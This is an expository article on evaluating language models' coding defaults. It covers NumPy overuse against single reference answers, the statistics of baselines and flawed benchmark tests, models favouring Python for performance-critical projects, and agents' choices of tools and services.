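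Real programming work is the obvious source of weights for any of these methods. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2025) examined 26,760 sets of changes that coding agents had proposed to software projects on GitHub. Of the 7,190 in Python, only 125 (under 2%) added an import of NumPy, and 60 added an import of pandas. The most common external library was pytest, a testing tool, with new imports in 812 of them. The Python changes drew on 948 different external libraries.

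Twist and Zhang contrast this variety with the narrow choices in the earlier study and suggest that the context of a project encourages broader use. The difference in tasks may explain as much of the contrast. Most software projects involve little numerical analysis, and an agent editing an existing file often finds the import it needs already there, which this method doesn't count. The agents and models also differ from those in the benchmark experiment, so comparing the two sets of rates doesn't isolate the effect of context.

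These figures can't serve directly as weights, because they record what agents chose, not what the work required. A mix based on them would make the agents' habits the standard. Twist and Zhang note that there is no established baseline for how often a developer should import a library. Changes that human programmers made to the same projects would be a better source, if they were made before those programmers began using language models.

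## What a single reference answer can show

Two competent programmers given the same task may disagree over whether to import NumPy, and a reference solution records only one programmer's choice. When a model imports NumPy and the reference doesn't, the model may be biased towards NumPy, or it may have written what many programmers would have written. Twist and colleagues had one reference per task, so their counts alone can't distinguish between these explanations. But a short calculation shows how many mismatches to expect from an unbiased model.

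### One draw from many acceptable solutions

Suppose that a share q of competent programmers would use a library on a given task. If the reference answer came from one of them at random, it uses the library with probability q and omits it with probability 1 − q. Now imagine a model that copies the programmers' distribution exactly, so that each of its samples also uses the library with probability q. Compared with those programmers, the model has no preference for the library. But the chance that a sample uses the library when the reference doesn't is still

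q(1 − q)

This is 9% if q is 0.9 or 0.1, and 25% if programmers are evenly split.

The opposite mismatch, where the reference uses the library and the model doesn't, is equally likely. Over many tasks, the two kinds cancel out in the total number of uses. A figure for off-reference use includes only the cases where the model uses the library and the reference doesn't, so it is above zero for an unbiased model whenever programmers disagree.

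How far above zero an unbiased model's off-reference use would be depends on q, which we can't determine from one reference per task. Take a benchmark where half of the references use the library. If every programmer would use it on half of the tasks and nobody would on the rest, the unbiased model would have no off-reference use. If programmers are evenly split on every task, half of the model's uses would be off-reference. The references would look the same in both cases.

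### Counting any of three responses

Twist and colleagues counted a library if any of three responses imported it. With k samples, the chance that none of them uses the library is (1 − q)^k, so the chance of off-reference use becomes

(1 − q)(1 − (1 − q)^k)

The model now has k chances to use the library, while the reference still has one.

In a toy benchmark, 90% of programmers would use the library on half of the tasks, and 10% would on the other half. The model uses it at the same rates.

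| | Tasks with q = 0.9 | Tasks with q = 0.1 | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One sample:** model uses the library | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| **One sample:** off-reference use | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| **Any of three:** model uses the library | 99.9% | 27.1% | 63.5% |
| **Any of three:** off-reference use | 10.0% | 24.4% | 17.2% |

The share of uses that are off-reference rises from 18% (9 of every 50) with one sample to 27% (17.2 of 63.5) with three, although the model hasn't changed. Nearly all of the increase comes from tasks where few programmers would use the library, because three tries give the model more chances to make an unusual choice.

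The measured shares for NumPy were between 35% and 45%, which is higher than 27%. The gap isn't an estimate of bias, because the toy values of q are invented and other values would give a different result. The toy benchmark does show that zero is the wrong point of comparison.

### McNemar's test when one side has three tries

In 172 tasks, either GPT-4o-mini or the reference answer used NumPy, but not both. Only the model used it in 133 of these tasks, and only the reference answer did in the other 39. McNemar's test, whose null hypothesis is an equal split, gives a p-value below one in a trillion.

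An equal split would be the right null hypothesis if the model had one response per task, since both kinds of mismatch would then have probability q(1 − q). With three responses it is wrong. Consider the four solutions to a task, three from the model and one from the reference, all drawn from the same distribution. If exactly one of the four uses NumPy, it is three times as likely to be one of the model's. If two or three of them use it, the only possible mismatch is one where the model has NumPy and the reference doesn't. An unbiased model should therefore have more than three mismatches of this kind for every one of the other. The exact ratio on a task is

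1 + 1/(1 − q) + 1/(1 − q)²

which is close to 3 when q is small and equals 7 when q is 0.5. GPT-4o-mini's ratio was 3.4. Against a null hypothesis of three to one, its 133 out of 172 is well within the range of chance.

An unbiased model could even produce GPT-4o-mini's whole table. Suppose that every programmer would use NumPy on 30% of the 525 tasks, and that 17% of programmers would use it on each of the others. About 220 references would then include NumPy, as they do in the real data. The expected counts for a model that copies these programmers, with three independent responses per task, are very close to the measured ones:

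| | Expected from an unbiased model | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Model and reference use NumPy | 184 | 181 |
| Only the model uses it | 131 | 133 |
| Only the reference uses it | 36 | 39 |
| Neither uses it | 174 | 172 |

The 30% and 17% were chosen to fit the table, and nobody has measured the real values. The match therefore shows that the published counts are compatible with no bias, despite the tiny p-value, but not that GPT-4o-mini is unbiased.

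The calculation also assumes that a model's three responses to a task are independent draws at the programmers' rate. If GPT-4o-mini always made the same choice on all three, the extra responses would add nothing, an equal split would be the right null hypothesis, and 133 against 39 would be strong evidence of overuse. The three choices are probably neither fully independent nor always the same. Twist and colleagues released their complete results, so anyone can check by scoring one response at a time. The unbiased model in the table would then have about 52 mismatches in each direction, and a large excess of off-reference use would be evidence that the model uses NumPy more than the people who wrote the references.

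The differences between models are harder to explain away. All eight models did the same tasks, so the expected counts for an unbiased model are the same for all of them. Yet Claude 3.5 Haiku used NumPy on 371 tasks and GPT-4o-mini on 314, both at a temperature of 1, so at most one of them can be using NumPy as often as the programmers would. Qwen-2.5-Coder, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-LLM all have ratios below 1.4, well below the minimum of three. Either they use NumPy less readily than the programmers would, or they mostly repeat the same answers, which is plausible at their default temperature of 0.7.

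### What happens when the reference changes

The argument so far treats the reference as a random draw, but real references come from a particular process that can have systematic tendencies. Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026), in *Same Output, Different Gold*, measured how much this matters by keeping the scored output fixed and changing only the reference. Their data come from a benchmark for finding personal information, such as names and phone numbers, in customer-service texts in six languages. Two annotators had independently labelled nearly every text. The benchmark's makers combined their labels into the official reference answers, and expert reviewers later relabelled a sample from scratch.

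This study scored the two annotators' own labels as if they were a system's answers. No language model was involved, so the effect may differ in size for models. The score is F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of marked passages that match the reference with the share of the reference's passages that were marked.

| | Official reference | Reviewers' reference | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
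| Annotator A | 91.62 | 86.67 | −4.95 |
| Annotator B | 88.79 | 86.79 | −2.00 |
| A's lead over B | 2.83 | −0.12 | −2.95 |

The choice of reference changed the annotators' relative standing as well as their scores. Annotator A was clearly ahead of B under the official reference but level with B under the reviewers' reference. A's lead fell by 2.95 points (95% confidence interval 1.97 to 3.87). In Hindi, A went from leading by 3.97 points to trailing by 1.30, although the second gap is too small to show that B was better.

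The cause was an undocumented rule for combining labels. When the annotators disagreed and nobody adjudicated, the software kept A's version in 98.7% of cases. This is a form of position bias in how the reference answers were produced. In most of the disagreements, neither annotator was clearly wrong. When both annotators marked the same stretch of text, they gave it the same type at least 95% of the time, but they often differed over where a passage began or ended, such as whether a title belongs to a name. A's conventions became the right answer in the official reference, so any model that happened to share them would have gained points.

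Kulshreshtha and colleagues tried to separate this copying from other effects of changing the reference by looking at texts where the official answer matched neither annotator, but the 135 such texts were too few to settle the question. They recommend that benchmarks publish a *reference-sensitivity band*, which is how far scores move when one defensible reference replaces another. Here the band is 6.3 points if computed from A's scores and 3.4 if computed from B's. Both figures are upper ends of confidence intervals, so they are high estimates of this benchmark's sensitivity, and they don't apply to other benchmarks.

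In a benchmark of mathematical modelling, a model that matches the single reference answer can disagree with nearly all the experts. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 18 problems from two student contests in which teams build a mathematical model of a real situation. Each problem has an *anchor*, a prize-winning paper whose answers the researchers reproduced in code. In one problem, teams had to assess whether momentum affects tennis matches. Ten of the eleven prize papers found that the data support momentum, but the anchor found that they don't.

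Wu and colleagues score a model by its average agreement with all the prize papers. On the tennis problem, a model that gives the majority answer scores 0.909, and one that gives the anchor's answer scores 0.091. If the anchor had been the only reference, the second model would have scored higher. In terms of the earlier calculation, q is 10/11 and the anchor was the unlikely draw. The majority isn't necessarily right either, since the answer depends on which of several valid statistical tests a team chooses. Wu and colleagues therefore leave the problem out of their headline rankings.

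A reference can also be wrong. On a problem about a dragon dance, the anchor's original answer was physically impossible, and the scoring penalised twelve models for computing the correct value. A larger panel of references might have shown that the anchor's answer was an outlier, but a check against the problem's physical constraints established that it was wrong.

*LEXARA-RF* (Palani and Setlur, 2026) estimates how often a response that doesn't match the reference is a legitimate alternative. Palani and Setlur studied systems that answer questions about data with a chart and a short explanation, where several chart types may suit the same question. They scored 120 responses twice, once against reference answers and once with checks that use only the question, the data and the response. The two scores differed substantially for 36 responses. Two annotators judged 44% of these to be valid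 alternatives, 32% to be differences of phrasing and 24% to be true errors.

These percentages apply only to responses where the two methods disagreed, so they don't mean that 44% of all mismatches with a reference are harmless. The annotators didn't see cases where both methods wrongly penalised a good chart or both missed a bad one. Still, the result shows that reading a sample of mismatches is worthwhile. Nobody has published a similar breakdown of GPT-4o-mini's 133 off-reference tasks, which two programmers could probably read in a few days.

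A response that gives the same answer as the reference can still lose marks if it is worded differently and the scoring compares text. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, rewrote correct answers to questions from DROP in other valid spellings, date formats and time formats. The share that the official scoring counted as exact matches fell from 100% to 33.3%. Their sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 36 to 92 percentage points. A study of imports largely avoids this problem, because a program either imports a library or doesn't. A study of how models phrase things would have to define which wordings count as the same option before it could measure a preference.

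### Tests written for one solution

Even when a benchmark grades programs with unit tests instead of comparing them to a reference answer, the tests often come from the same source as the reference and may reject working programs that don't resemble it.

SWE-bench Verified, the best-documented case, has 500 tasks drawn from real bug reports and feature requests in open-source Python projects. A model sees the report and the code before the fix, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. Many of those tests came from the human developers' own change. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of them,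 the tests required specific implementation details and so rejected many programs that worked.

One task asks for a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the developers created in their fix. The task description never mentions that name, so a model can solve the problem completely and still fail because it gave its function another name.

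The audit covered the tasks that were hardest for a strong model rather than a random sample, and flawed tests are likely to be concentrated in those tasks. The 59.4% is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, and the audit gives no rate for the other 362.

If a researcher studying a model's preferences keeps only the responses that pass a set of tests, overly strict tests will remove valid alternatives and leave responses that resemble the reference answer. The model will then appear to agree with the reference more than it does.

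Memorised solutions have a similar effect, because a model that remembers a reference may also copy its choice of library, and so use other libraries less often than it would on new work. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the developers' fix, or exact details of the task description, for some of the tasks. On a task from Django, a framework for building websites, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from Django's release notes while working on the solution. Twist and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing a version of BigCodeBench released after their models' training data ended, although the benchmark had been public in an earlier form since 2024.

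OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken, and overly strict tests are again among the main causes.

### Better baselines and their costs

#### Several independent references

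The most direct remedy is to ask more people to solve each task. Two programmers working independently disagree about a library with probability 2q(1 − q), which is twice the off-reference rate of an unbiased model sampled once. A researcher can therefore estimate that rate by halving the share of tasks on which the two programmers disagree.

Estimating an unbiased model's off-reference rate doesn't require a second solution for every task. If two programmers disagreed on 18 of 100 randomly chosen tasks, the estimated rate would be 9%, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. To find what an unbiased model would score under the any-of-three rule, however, a researcher would need four references per task, one to use as the reference and three to use in place of the model's responses.

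Good references take a lot of work to produce. *STEPSTEM*, a benchmark of 283 graduate-level science and engineering problems described in *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026), allows several reference solutions per problem. Eight experts prepared the problems, and a language model helped propose alternative strategies, but only 72 problems have a second solution and only 14 have a third. Wu and colleagues avoided the work of writing solutions by using 99 existing prize papers, but the number per problem ranges from 1 to 18, with a median of 4. Four papers give only a rough idea of q, because even if experts were evenly split, four of them would all make the same choice one time in eight. A panel of language models would take less work than either approach, but the models might share the default being studied.

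How the references were selected also matters. The experts behind STEPSTEM kept an alternative solution only if it differed substantially from those they already had. This helps when judging whether an answer is correct, because more methods earn credit, but it is misleading in a study of preferences, because a method that one expert in fifty would use counts as much as the method everyone else uses. References for measuring q should come from people who worked separately, and should include duplicates.

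#### Equal numbers on both sides

STEPSTEM gives a response its best score against any of the references. In a study of preferences, this rule would produce the opposite error to the any-of-three rule. If the toy benchmark had three references per task and one response from the model, and counted off-reference use only when none of the references had the library, the unbiased model's share would fall from 18% to 7%. The model would also omit the library on more tasks than it added it, so it would appear to underuse the library.

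The solution is to compare one response with one reference at a time and average over all the pairs. For the NumPy study, this means scoring each of the three responses separately and averaging the scores within each task. This needs no new data and uses every response. The only loss is the result for whether a model ever used NumPy on a task, which did not measure preference.

#### Tests and checklists that accept any valid option

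According to OpenAI, ideal tests would ignore unimportant implementation details while still catching shortcuts. Both audits show how much work this takes. For SWE-Bench Pro, software flagged 286 suspect tasks, and five engineers then reviewed each one. Loosening the tests too much lets incomplete solutions pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers most often chose tests that check too little as the main problem. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish its audit results and the hidden requirements its tests assume, so that readers can at least see which solutions the scoring excludes.

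For tasks without a testable answer, a *rubric* can replace the reference. It is a list of requirements that a judge marks as met or not met. Expert-written rubrics are expensive, and some collections have needed hundreds of physicians or bankers. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) generate rubrics automatically and instruct the model that adds requirements not to tie them to one way of solving the task. But the first draft is based only on a strong model's example responses. If that model always used NumPy, a requirement that favours NumPy could enter the rubric and survive, because later steps mainly remove requirements that weaker models meet more often than stronger models do.

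Palani and Setlur's checks have a similar weakness. They need no reference answers and cost about $5 for all 120 responses, but their chart-type score gives full marks to an existing recommendation system's top suggestion and half marks to its other suggestions. A system being tested that chose the second suggestion would lose points even if both charts were equally good.

Tests and rubrics also can't supply a baseline. They establish which options are acceptable, but not how often an unbiased model would choose each.

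#### The removal test

A reference solution that uses NumPy doesn't prove that the task needs it, since the programmer may also have imported it out of habit. GPT-4o-mini and the reference both used NumPy on 181 of the 525 tasks. The usual analysis counts all of these as agreement, but some of the tasks may not have needed NumPy.

A *removal test* can show whether a task requires NumPy. The researcher gives the model the task with NumPy unavailable, runs the benchmark's unit tests on the results, and compares the pass rate with that of ordinary responses. If the model passes about as often without NumPy, the task doesn't require it. Comparing the length and speed of the programs would also show whether importing NumPy was useful.

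The standard-library prompt that Twist and colleagues tried comes closest, but it discouraged every external library and let the model decide what was necessary. They also reported only which libraries the programs imported, so readers can't tell whether the programs without NumPy worked.

A proper removal test takes little human time, because the tasks and unit tests already exist, but it has practical difficulties. Uninstalling NumPy would also break Pandas and Matplotlib, which depend on it, so the researcher would instead have to block direct imports of NumPy in the generated program. Some unit tests may require a NumPy array, and these would reject valid alternatives just as the pylint tests do. Failures are also ambiguous, because a model may fail without NumPy either because the task needs it or because the model's training included few such programs written without it.

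Passing the removal test isn't evidence of bias on its own, because most programmers might also use NumPy on a task that can be done without it. The strongest evidence of a default would come from tasks that don't need the library, where few programmers choose it but the model nearly always does.

### When one reference is enough

If one working reference leaves an option out, the task doesn't require that option. One reference per task is also enough to estimate a model's average excess over the reference writers, if there are many tasks and the study scores one response at a time. The chance element in each reference then averages out. On a benchmark of 525 tasks like those in the toy example, it would contribute a standard error of only 1.3 percentage points. A second reference for every task would reduce this to 0.9, which would rarely be worth the extra work. This assumes that many people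 wrote the references separately. If one person or one language model wrote them all, adding tasks would only measure that author's habits more precisely.

The reference cancels out of a comparison between two models' selection rates on the same tasks. If the models use a library at rates A and B and the references use it at rate R, the difference between the models' excesses over the reference is (A − R) − (B − R) = A − B. Scores for agreement with the reference can change with the choice of reference. In the study by Kulshreshtha and colleagues, changing the reference moved the score gap between two fixed outputs by almost three points.

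For a single task, one reference provides very little evidence of how unusual a model's choice is. Suppose a model imports NumPy in all hundred responses to a task and the reference doesn't use it. If 95% of programmers would have imported NumPy, a randomly chosen reference would still omit it one time in twenty.

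## Python for projects that call for a faster language

Python is quick to write but slow to run, so programmers often choose another language when speed matters. Twist and colleagues asked the eight models from their library experiment to start five projects that seemed to need speed or low-level control. The researchers didn't specify a language, and the models still used Python more than any other.

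These projects have no reference solutions, so the study uses as baselines the researchers' judgement of which languages suit each project and the languages each model recommends when asked.

### Five projects and eight models

The researchers started with problems from six programming benchmarks and collected three responses to each. Depending on the model, at least one response used Python for 90% to 97% of the problems. This is weak evidence of a bias, because most of the problems are short exercises that Python handles well. The models' choices varied more on one benchmark, whose task descriptions come from comments in Java programs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used Java for 54% of those tasks and Python for 39%.

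For the main test, Twist and colleagues picked five projects for which they considered Python a poor choice. They asked each model 100 times to write the initial code for each one, which gave 4,000 responses. The table gives the number of models that used Python more than any other language:

| Project | Models that used Python most (of 8) | Most used by the others |
|---|---|---|
| Web server for many simultaneous requests | 2 | JavaScript, Go |
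| Cross-platform graphical application | 4 | JavaScript, Dart |
| Low-latency trading platform | 7 | Java |
| Parallel processing library | 6 | C++ |
| System-level command-line application | 4 (one tied with C) | C, C++ |

Python was the most used language in 23 of the 40 model-project pairs, or 58%. JavaScript came next with eight. Rust never appeared, although it is a fast compiled language and the researchers considered it a good choice for several of the projects.

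The 58% share for Python in the abstract is a share of model-project pairs, not of responses. Mistral-7B used Python in 53% of its responses for the trading platform (the other 47% had no identifiable language), and that pair counts as much as one in which the model used Python every time. Adding up the published percentages puts Python in roughly 55% of the 4,000 responses, which is close to the share by pairs, but the two measures could differ widely. For example, a model that used Python in 51% of its responses to every project would score 100% by pairs.

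Python's lead varied a lot between projects, from two models on the web server to seven on the trading platform. If the five projects were a random sample of similar projects, the 95% confidence interval for the 58% figure would run from about 27% to 88%, and more responses per project would barely narrow it. But the projects weren't a random sample, since the researchers chose them to challenge a preference for Python that they had already seen.

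### Is Python a poor choice for these projects?

The case against Python is strongest for the trading platform, because the prompt requires low latency and a compiled language such as C++ gives a programmer much tighter control over delays. But the prompt doesn't include a latency limit. Python is too slow for a platform that has to react within microseconds, though it could still work for one that trades a few times a minute.

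The case against Python is weakest for the graphical application. The prompt specifies a "modern cross-platform application" and mentions neither speed nor memory. Twist and colleagues favour C and C++ because these languages draw to the screen faster. But many programmers would choose JavaScript or Dart, as several of the models did, and Python would be adequate for a simple form with a few buttons.

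For the parallel library, the researchers argue that Python lacks true parallelism because a lock allows only one thread to run Python code at a time. They cite a proposal to make that lock optional. Python's developers later accepted it, and version 3.14, released in October 2025, officially supports a build without the lock. Even with the lock, a Python program can use several processor cores by starting several processes. A parallel library for Python programmers also needs at least a Python interface, but the prompt doesn't specify who the library is for.

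The remaining two prompts are also vague. A web server may spend most of its time waiting for a database, in which case a faster language would help little. "System-level programming" could mean a device driver, for which Python would be a poor choice, or a script that lists running processes, which many people would write in Python. All five prompts are requests for initial code only, which a programmer might well write in Python and replace later.

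However, counting only Python understates the problem under the researchers' own standard. They name C, C++ and Rust as examples of the best languages for these projects, and one of these was the clear favourite in only six of the 40 pairs. JavaScript accounts for many of the others.

#### Skill and popularity

A model may use Python because it writes better Python. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) tested five recent models as coding agents on problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. In unfamiliar languages, the agents repeatedly wrote programs that didn't compile, and they sometimes worked out a solution in Python first. For a model that struggles to write working Rust, Python could be the more useful choice. Twist and colleagues didn't run the projects' code, so their results can't show whether the models would have done worse in another language.

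Popularity is another possible explanation. Twist and colleagues note that Python became the top language on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, by number of contributors only in 2024. An even sample of GitHub should therefore contain a more balanced mix of languages than the models produce, and they suspect that the models' developers favoured Python when choosing training data or in later training. According to GitHub's *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)*, TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type checking, overtook Python as the site's most used language in August 2025. That was too late to affect these eight models. Overall popularity is also a poor baseline for a particular project, because people may use different languages for trading platforms than for their work as a whole.

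The programmer Ronacher (2026) argues in *Fast and Hard Code* that language choice now matters much less, because a language model can rewrite a program in another language and people can direct it to write in languages they don't know. Ronacher sees more projects in Rust and Zig as a result, but gives examples rather than counts. If Ronacher is right, a default towards Python matters most for users who don't know enough to ask for another language.

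### Comparing a model's choices with its advice

The second baseline comes from the model itself, which avoids some of the dispute over which language suits a project. In separate sessions, Twist and colleagues asked each model to rank the best languages for each project. They averaged the positions over several responses to get one recommendation ranking. They also ranked the languages the model had actually used by how often it used them.

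GPT-4o-mini's recommendations for the web server were, in order, Go, Rust, JavaScript, C++, Java, C#, Elixir, Python, PHP, Kotlin, Ruby and Scala. In practice it used JavaScript in 73% of its responses, Python in 28% and Go in 2%. (The total exceeds 100% because one response can contain several languages.)

To compare the rankings, the researchers used *Kendall's tau*, which looks at every possible pair of languages. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same language ahead, and discordant if they disagree. Any language missing from a ranking is tied for last place in it. The version of tau that allows for ties is

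τ = (C − D) / √(R × U)

where C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, R is the number of pairs that the recommendation ranking doesn't tie, and U is the same number for the usage ranking. Without ties, identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1.

Twelve languages make 66 pairs, and the recommendation ranking has no ties, so R is 66. The nine languages that GPT-4o-mini never used are tied in the usage ranking, which leaves U at 30. Of those 30 pairs, 22 are concordant and 8 are discordant, so tau is 14 / √(66 × 30), or 0.31. The p-value is about 0.20.

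This tau is positive even though the model used its top recommendation in only 2% of responses. Most concordant pairs consist of a language the model used and a lower-ranked one it didn't use, such as JavaScript and Scala. Tau gives such pairs the same weight as the pair of Go and JavaScript, although the latter matters far more to a user.

#### Why none of the correlations was significant

None of the 40 correlations for languages reached significance at the 5% level. The test could hardly have given any other result, so this is not strong evidence that the models fail to follow their own advice.

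If a model recommends ten languages and then uses its first choice in all 100 responses, it has followed its advice perfectly, but tau is only √(2/10), or 0.45, because the nine unused languages are tied. The result isn't significant either, since a random ordering of the recommendations would put the language it used first one time in ten. The usual approximation for tied rankings gives a p-value of 0.12, and the p-value stays above 0.08 however many languages the model recommends.

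In more than half of the 40 pairs, the model used only one language, so tau could not be statistically significant. When it used two of the ten recommended languages, only a perfect match between the rankings would reach the 5% level. Collecting more responses wouldn't help, because tau depends only on the order of the languages, not on how often the model used each one.

#### How often the first choices matched

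Directly comparing the languages the models recommended with the ones they used is more informative. A model's top recommendation was also the language it used most in only 7 of the 40 pairs. Twist and colleagues conclude from this that the models contradict their recommendations 83% of the time. None of the seven matches was for the web server or the trading platform.

Some of the mismatches are minor. Llama-3.2-3B recommended Rust first and Go second for the web server, but always used Go. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended Rust first and C++ second for the parallel library, but used C++ in 96% of its responses. Counting a match with either of the top two recommendations would raise the total from 7 to 13.

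Other uses of Python are much harder to excuse. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama-3.2-3B both left Python out of their top five languages for the system-level application and the parallel library, but then used it in every response for both projects.

An inconsistency like this doesn't show which answer is better. A model asked for the best languages may repeat the common view that C++ is for fast programs, while a model asked for initial code may write code that a beginner can read and run. A programmer might also recommend C++ for a finished trading platform but sketch the first version in Python. The recommendation prompt did specify initial code, which weakens this explanation, although a model could easily give more weight to the words "best" and "low-latency".

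### What changed the choice

Twist and colleagues reran the five projects with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-Coder at temperatures of 0, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Temperature made little difference. GPT-4o-mini wrote the trading platform in Python every time at the three lower settings. At 1.5 it used Python in 65% of responses, but hardly any responses used another language, so the rest probably contained no code that the researchers' script could identify.

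At a temperature of 0, GPT-4o-mini used JavaScript for 73% of its web servers and Python for 27%, though in theory it should have made the same choice every time. Tiny differences in how a company's computers carry out the same calculation can change the choice when two options are almost equally likely, which may be what happened here.

The reruns also cast doubt on some of the original results. In the main experiment, Qwen-2.5-Coder ran at its default temperature of 0.7 and used C++ for the parallel library all 100 times. In the reruns, it used Python in 69% of responses at a temperature of 0.5 and 56% at 1.0. This pair, one of 40, would have counted for Python if the researchers had used the reruns. The difference from the main experiment is too large to be chance. The company running the model may have changed something between the experiments, or the original 100 responses may not have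 been independent.

Adding a sentence to the prompt had a much larger effect. The researchers tried three additions, which told the model to:

- think step by step about which language to use and why
- double-check its reasoning for the language before writing code
- list the best languages in order, then use the list to inform its choice

These are GPT-4o-mini's results for the trading platform:

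| Prompt | Python | C++ | Rust | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Step by step | 9% | 88% | 2% | 5% |
| Double-check | 7% | 66% | 12% | 15% |
| List first | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The top recommendation from the earlier sessions was the most used language in 23 of 30 combinations of model, project and prompt addition, compared with 3 of 10 combinations of model and project under the original prompt. Rust appeared in none of the 4,000 original responses, but it appeared in 61% of GPT-4o-mini's parallel libraries when the model listed languages first.

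#### A default revealed or a new choice

These results rule out the explanation that GPT-4o-mini used Python because it couldn't produce C++ for a trading platform or didn't associate C++ with low latency. The project was the same under all four prompts, so its needs can't explain the change in language. The simplest explanation is that the model uses Python by default when the prompt doesn't draw attention to the language.

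But the additions may also have created a preference for C++. A language model continues the text it has already written, so once it has put C++ at the top of a list it was told to use, Python would be an odd continuation. The 100% may therefore reflect instruction-following as much as a judgement about the project. The double-check prompt doesn't involve a list, and its effect was smaller, although C++ still replaced Python as the usual choice.

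To help separate these explanations, a researcher could, as a control, ask for the same kind of list before a project that suits Python, such as a script to summarise a spreadsheet. If the model returned to Python, the list would be helping it fit the language to the project. If it still chose C++, the request for a list would be pushing it towards languages with a reputation for speed.

The original experiment needs a matched control too. Each of its projects appears in only one form, so the results can't show how much the demand for speed affected the choice of language. Asking for a trading platform with and without the words "low-latency" would test this. Any extra use of C++ in the low-latency version would be due to the task, even if Python remained the most common language.

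### More projects and more acceptable languages

LangChoiceBench, a follow-up benchmark from August 2026, addresses several of these weaknesses. It has 28 projects in seven areas, including mobile apps, games and embedded devices, and it keeps the trading platform and the web server from the original five. Each project has three wordings of the request for code and three of the request for recommendations. Its makers advise taking 20 responses to each wording of the code request, or 1,680 per model.

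If the results varied between the 28 projects as much as they did between the original five, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 9 percentage points on either side of the estimate instead of 30.

Each project also comes with lists of preferred, acceptable and unsuitable languages. For a native iPhone app, Swift is preferred, while Objective-C and Dart are acceptable. Using Dart therefore doesn't count as a mistake, although it would if the benchmark accepted only Swift as its reference answer. The case against Python is also much stronger for some of the new projects than for the original five. For example, browsers run extensions in JavaScript, so a Python extension would need a translation layer to work.

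For other projects, the case for another language depends on facts missing from the prompt. The benchmark's notes on the trading platform require a response within 50 microseconds, but the prompt asks only for low latency. Another prompt describes a service for a large company with "existing corporate systems". The preferred languages are Java and Kotlin because, according to the notes, those systems run on Java's platform, but the prompt doesn't mention Java. A model that chose C# would be wrong by the benchmark's standard even though it ignored nothing in the request.

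LangChoiceBench also has no projects for which Python is the right choice. A model that never used Python would avoid the unsuitable language on all 28 projects, even if it also avoided Python for tasks that suit it, such as a spreadsheet script. The benchmark can measure how often a model uses Python where the benchmark's makers think it shouldn't, but it can't distinguish good judgement from a general aversion to Python.

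The benchmark is aimed at reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. These models might compare languages without being told to, much as GPT-4o-mini did when the researchers added an instruction. If so, their choices should match their own recommendations more closely than the 2024 models' choices matched theirs, and the paired prompts make this easy to check.

### Choices in an existing project

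Programmers often use a model in a project that already has a language. Ong and Vikati (2026) studied this situation in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*. They placed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in four small starter projects, three in JavaScript or TypeScript and one in Python. They then made open-ended requests that named no tool, such as "add user authentication". Three Claude models each responded to every prompt three times, giving 2,430 responses in total.

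Each project already had a language, so the study measures choices of tools and services, not languages. Those choices varied with the project. When asked how to put the program online, the agent recommended the hosting service Vercel for every JavaScript project and usually Railway for the Python one. But the study has no independent measure of which service suited each project better. Ong and Vikati acknowledge that they can't separate a tool's quality from how often it appears in training data.

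The study also can't repeat the comparison between advice and use, because the analysis records one main pick from each response whether the prompt asks what to use or asks the agent to add a feature. Claude itself extracted these picks and found a clear one in 2,073 of the 2,430 responses. The responses come from only 54 combinations of project and type of tool, so their number overstates the variety of situations.

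The main finding is that Claude Code tends to build things itself instead of using existing tools. "Custom" solutions were the most common choice, with 252 picks, ahead of GitHub Actions, a service that tests and releases code automatically, with 152. This comparison favours custom solutions because they were counted across 12 types of tool, while GitHub Actions could be chosen for only one, where it received 94% of the picks.

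The custom label also covers solutions with little in common, such as a home-made login system and a hand-written style sheet. Across the ten types for which the study publishes a custom count, 242 of 938 responses (26%) were custom solutions. The share was 69% for feature flags, which are switches for turning parts of a program on and off, but only 9% for payments. Ong and Vikati read 50 of the custom responses and judged about 80% to be genuine cases of building from scratch.

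Ong and Vikati published the study through their firm, Amplifying. In part of it, they warn software tool companies that a product the agent doesn't pick will be "invisible" to many new projects, and they call knowing what it picks competitive intelligence. A firm with that message benefits from making agents' preferences look strong, so there is reason to rely more on the counts for each type of tool than on the combined ranking.

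## Choosing among interchangeable tools

Ong and Vikati couldn't tell whether Claude Code recommended a service because it suited the project or because its name came up often in training. One way around this problem is to offer a model several options that do the same job. If they are equally good, quality can't explain why a model keeps picking one, and an equal split is the natural baseline.

*BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used this baseline to study how models choose *tools*, which here are online services a model can call, for example to get a weather forecast. The model can't see how a tool works, so it chooses by reading each tool's name, description and parameters (the inputs it needs). All seven models in the study were far from an equal split. How much of that is bias depends on whether the tools are interchangeable.

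### Ten groups of five tools

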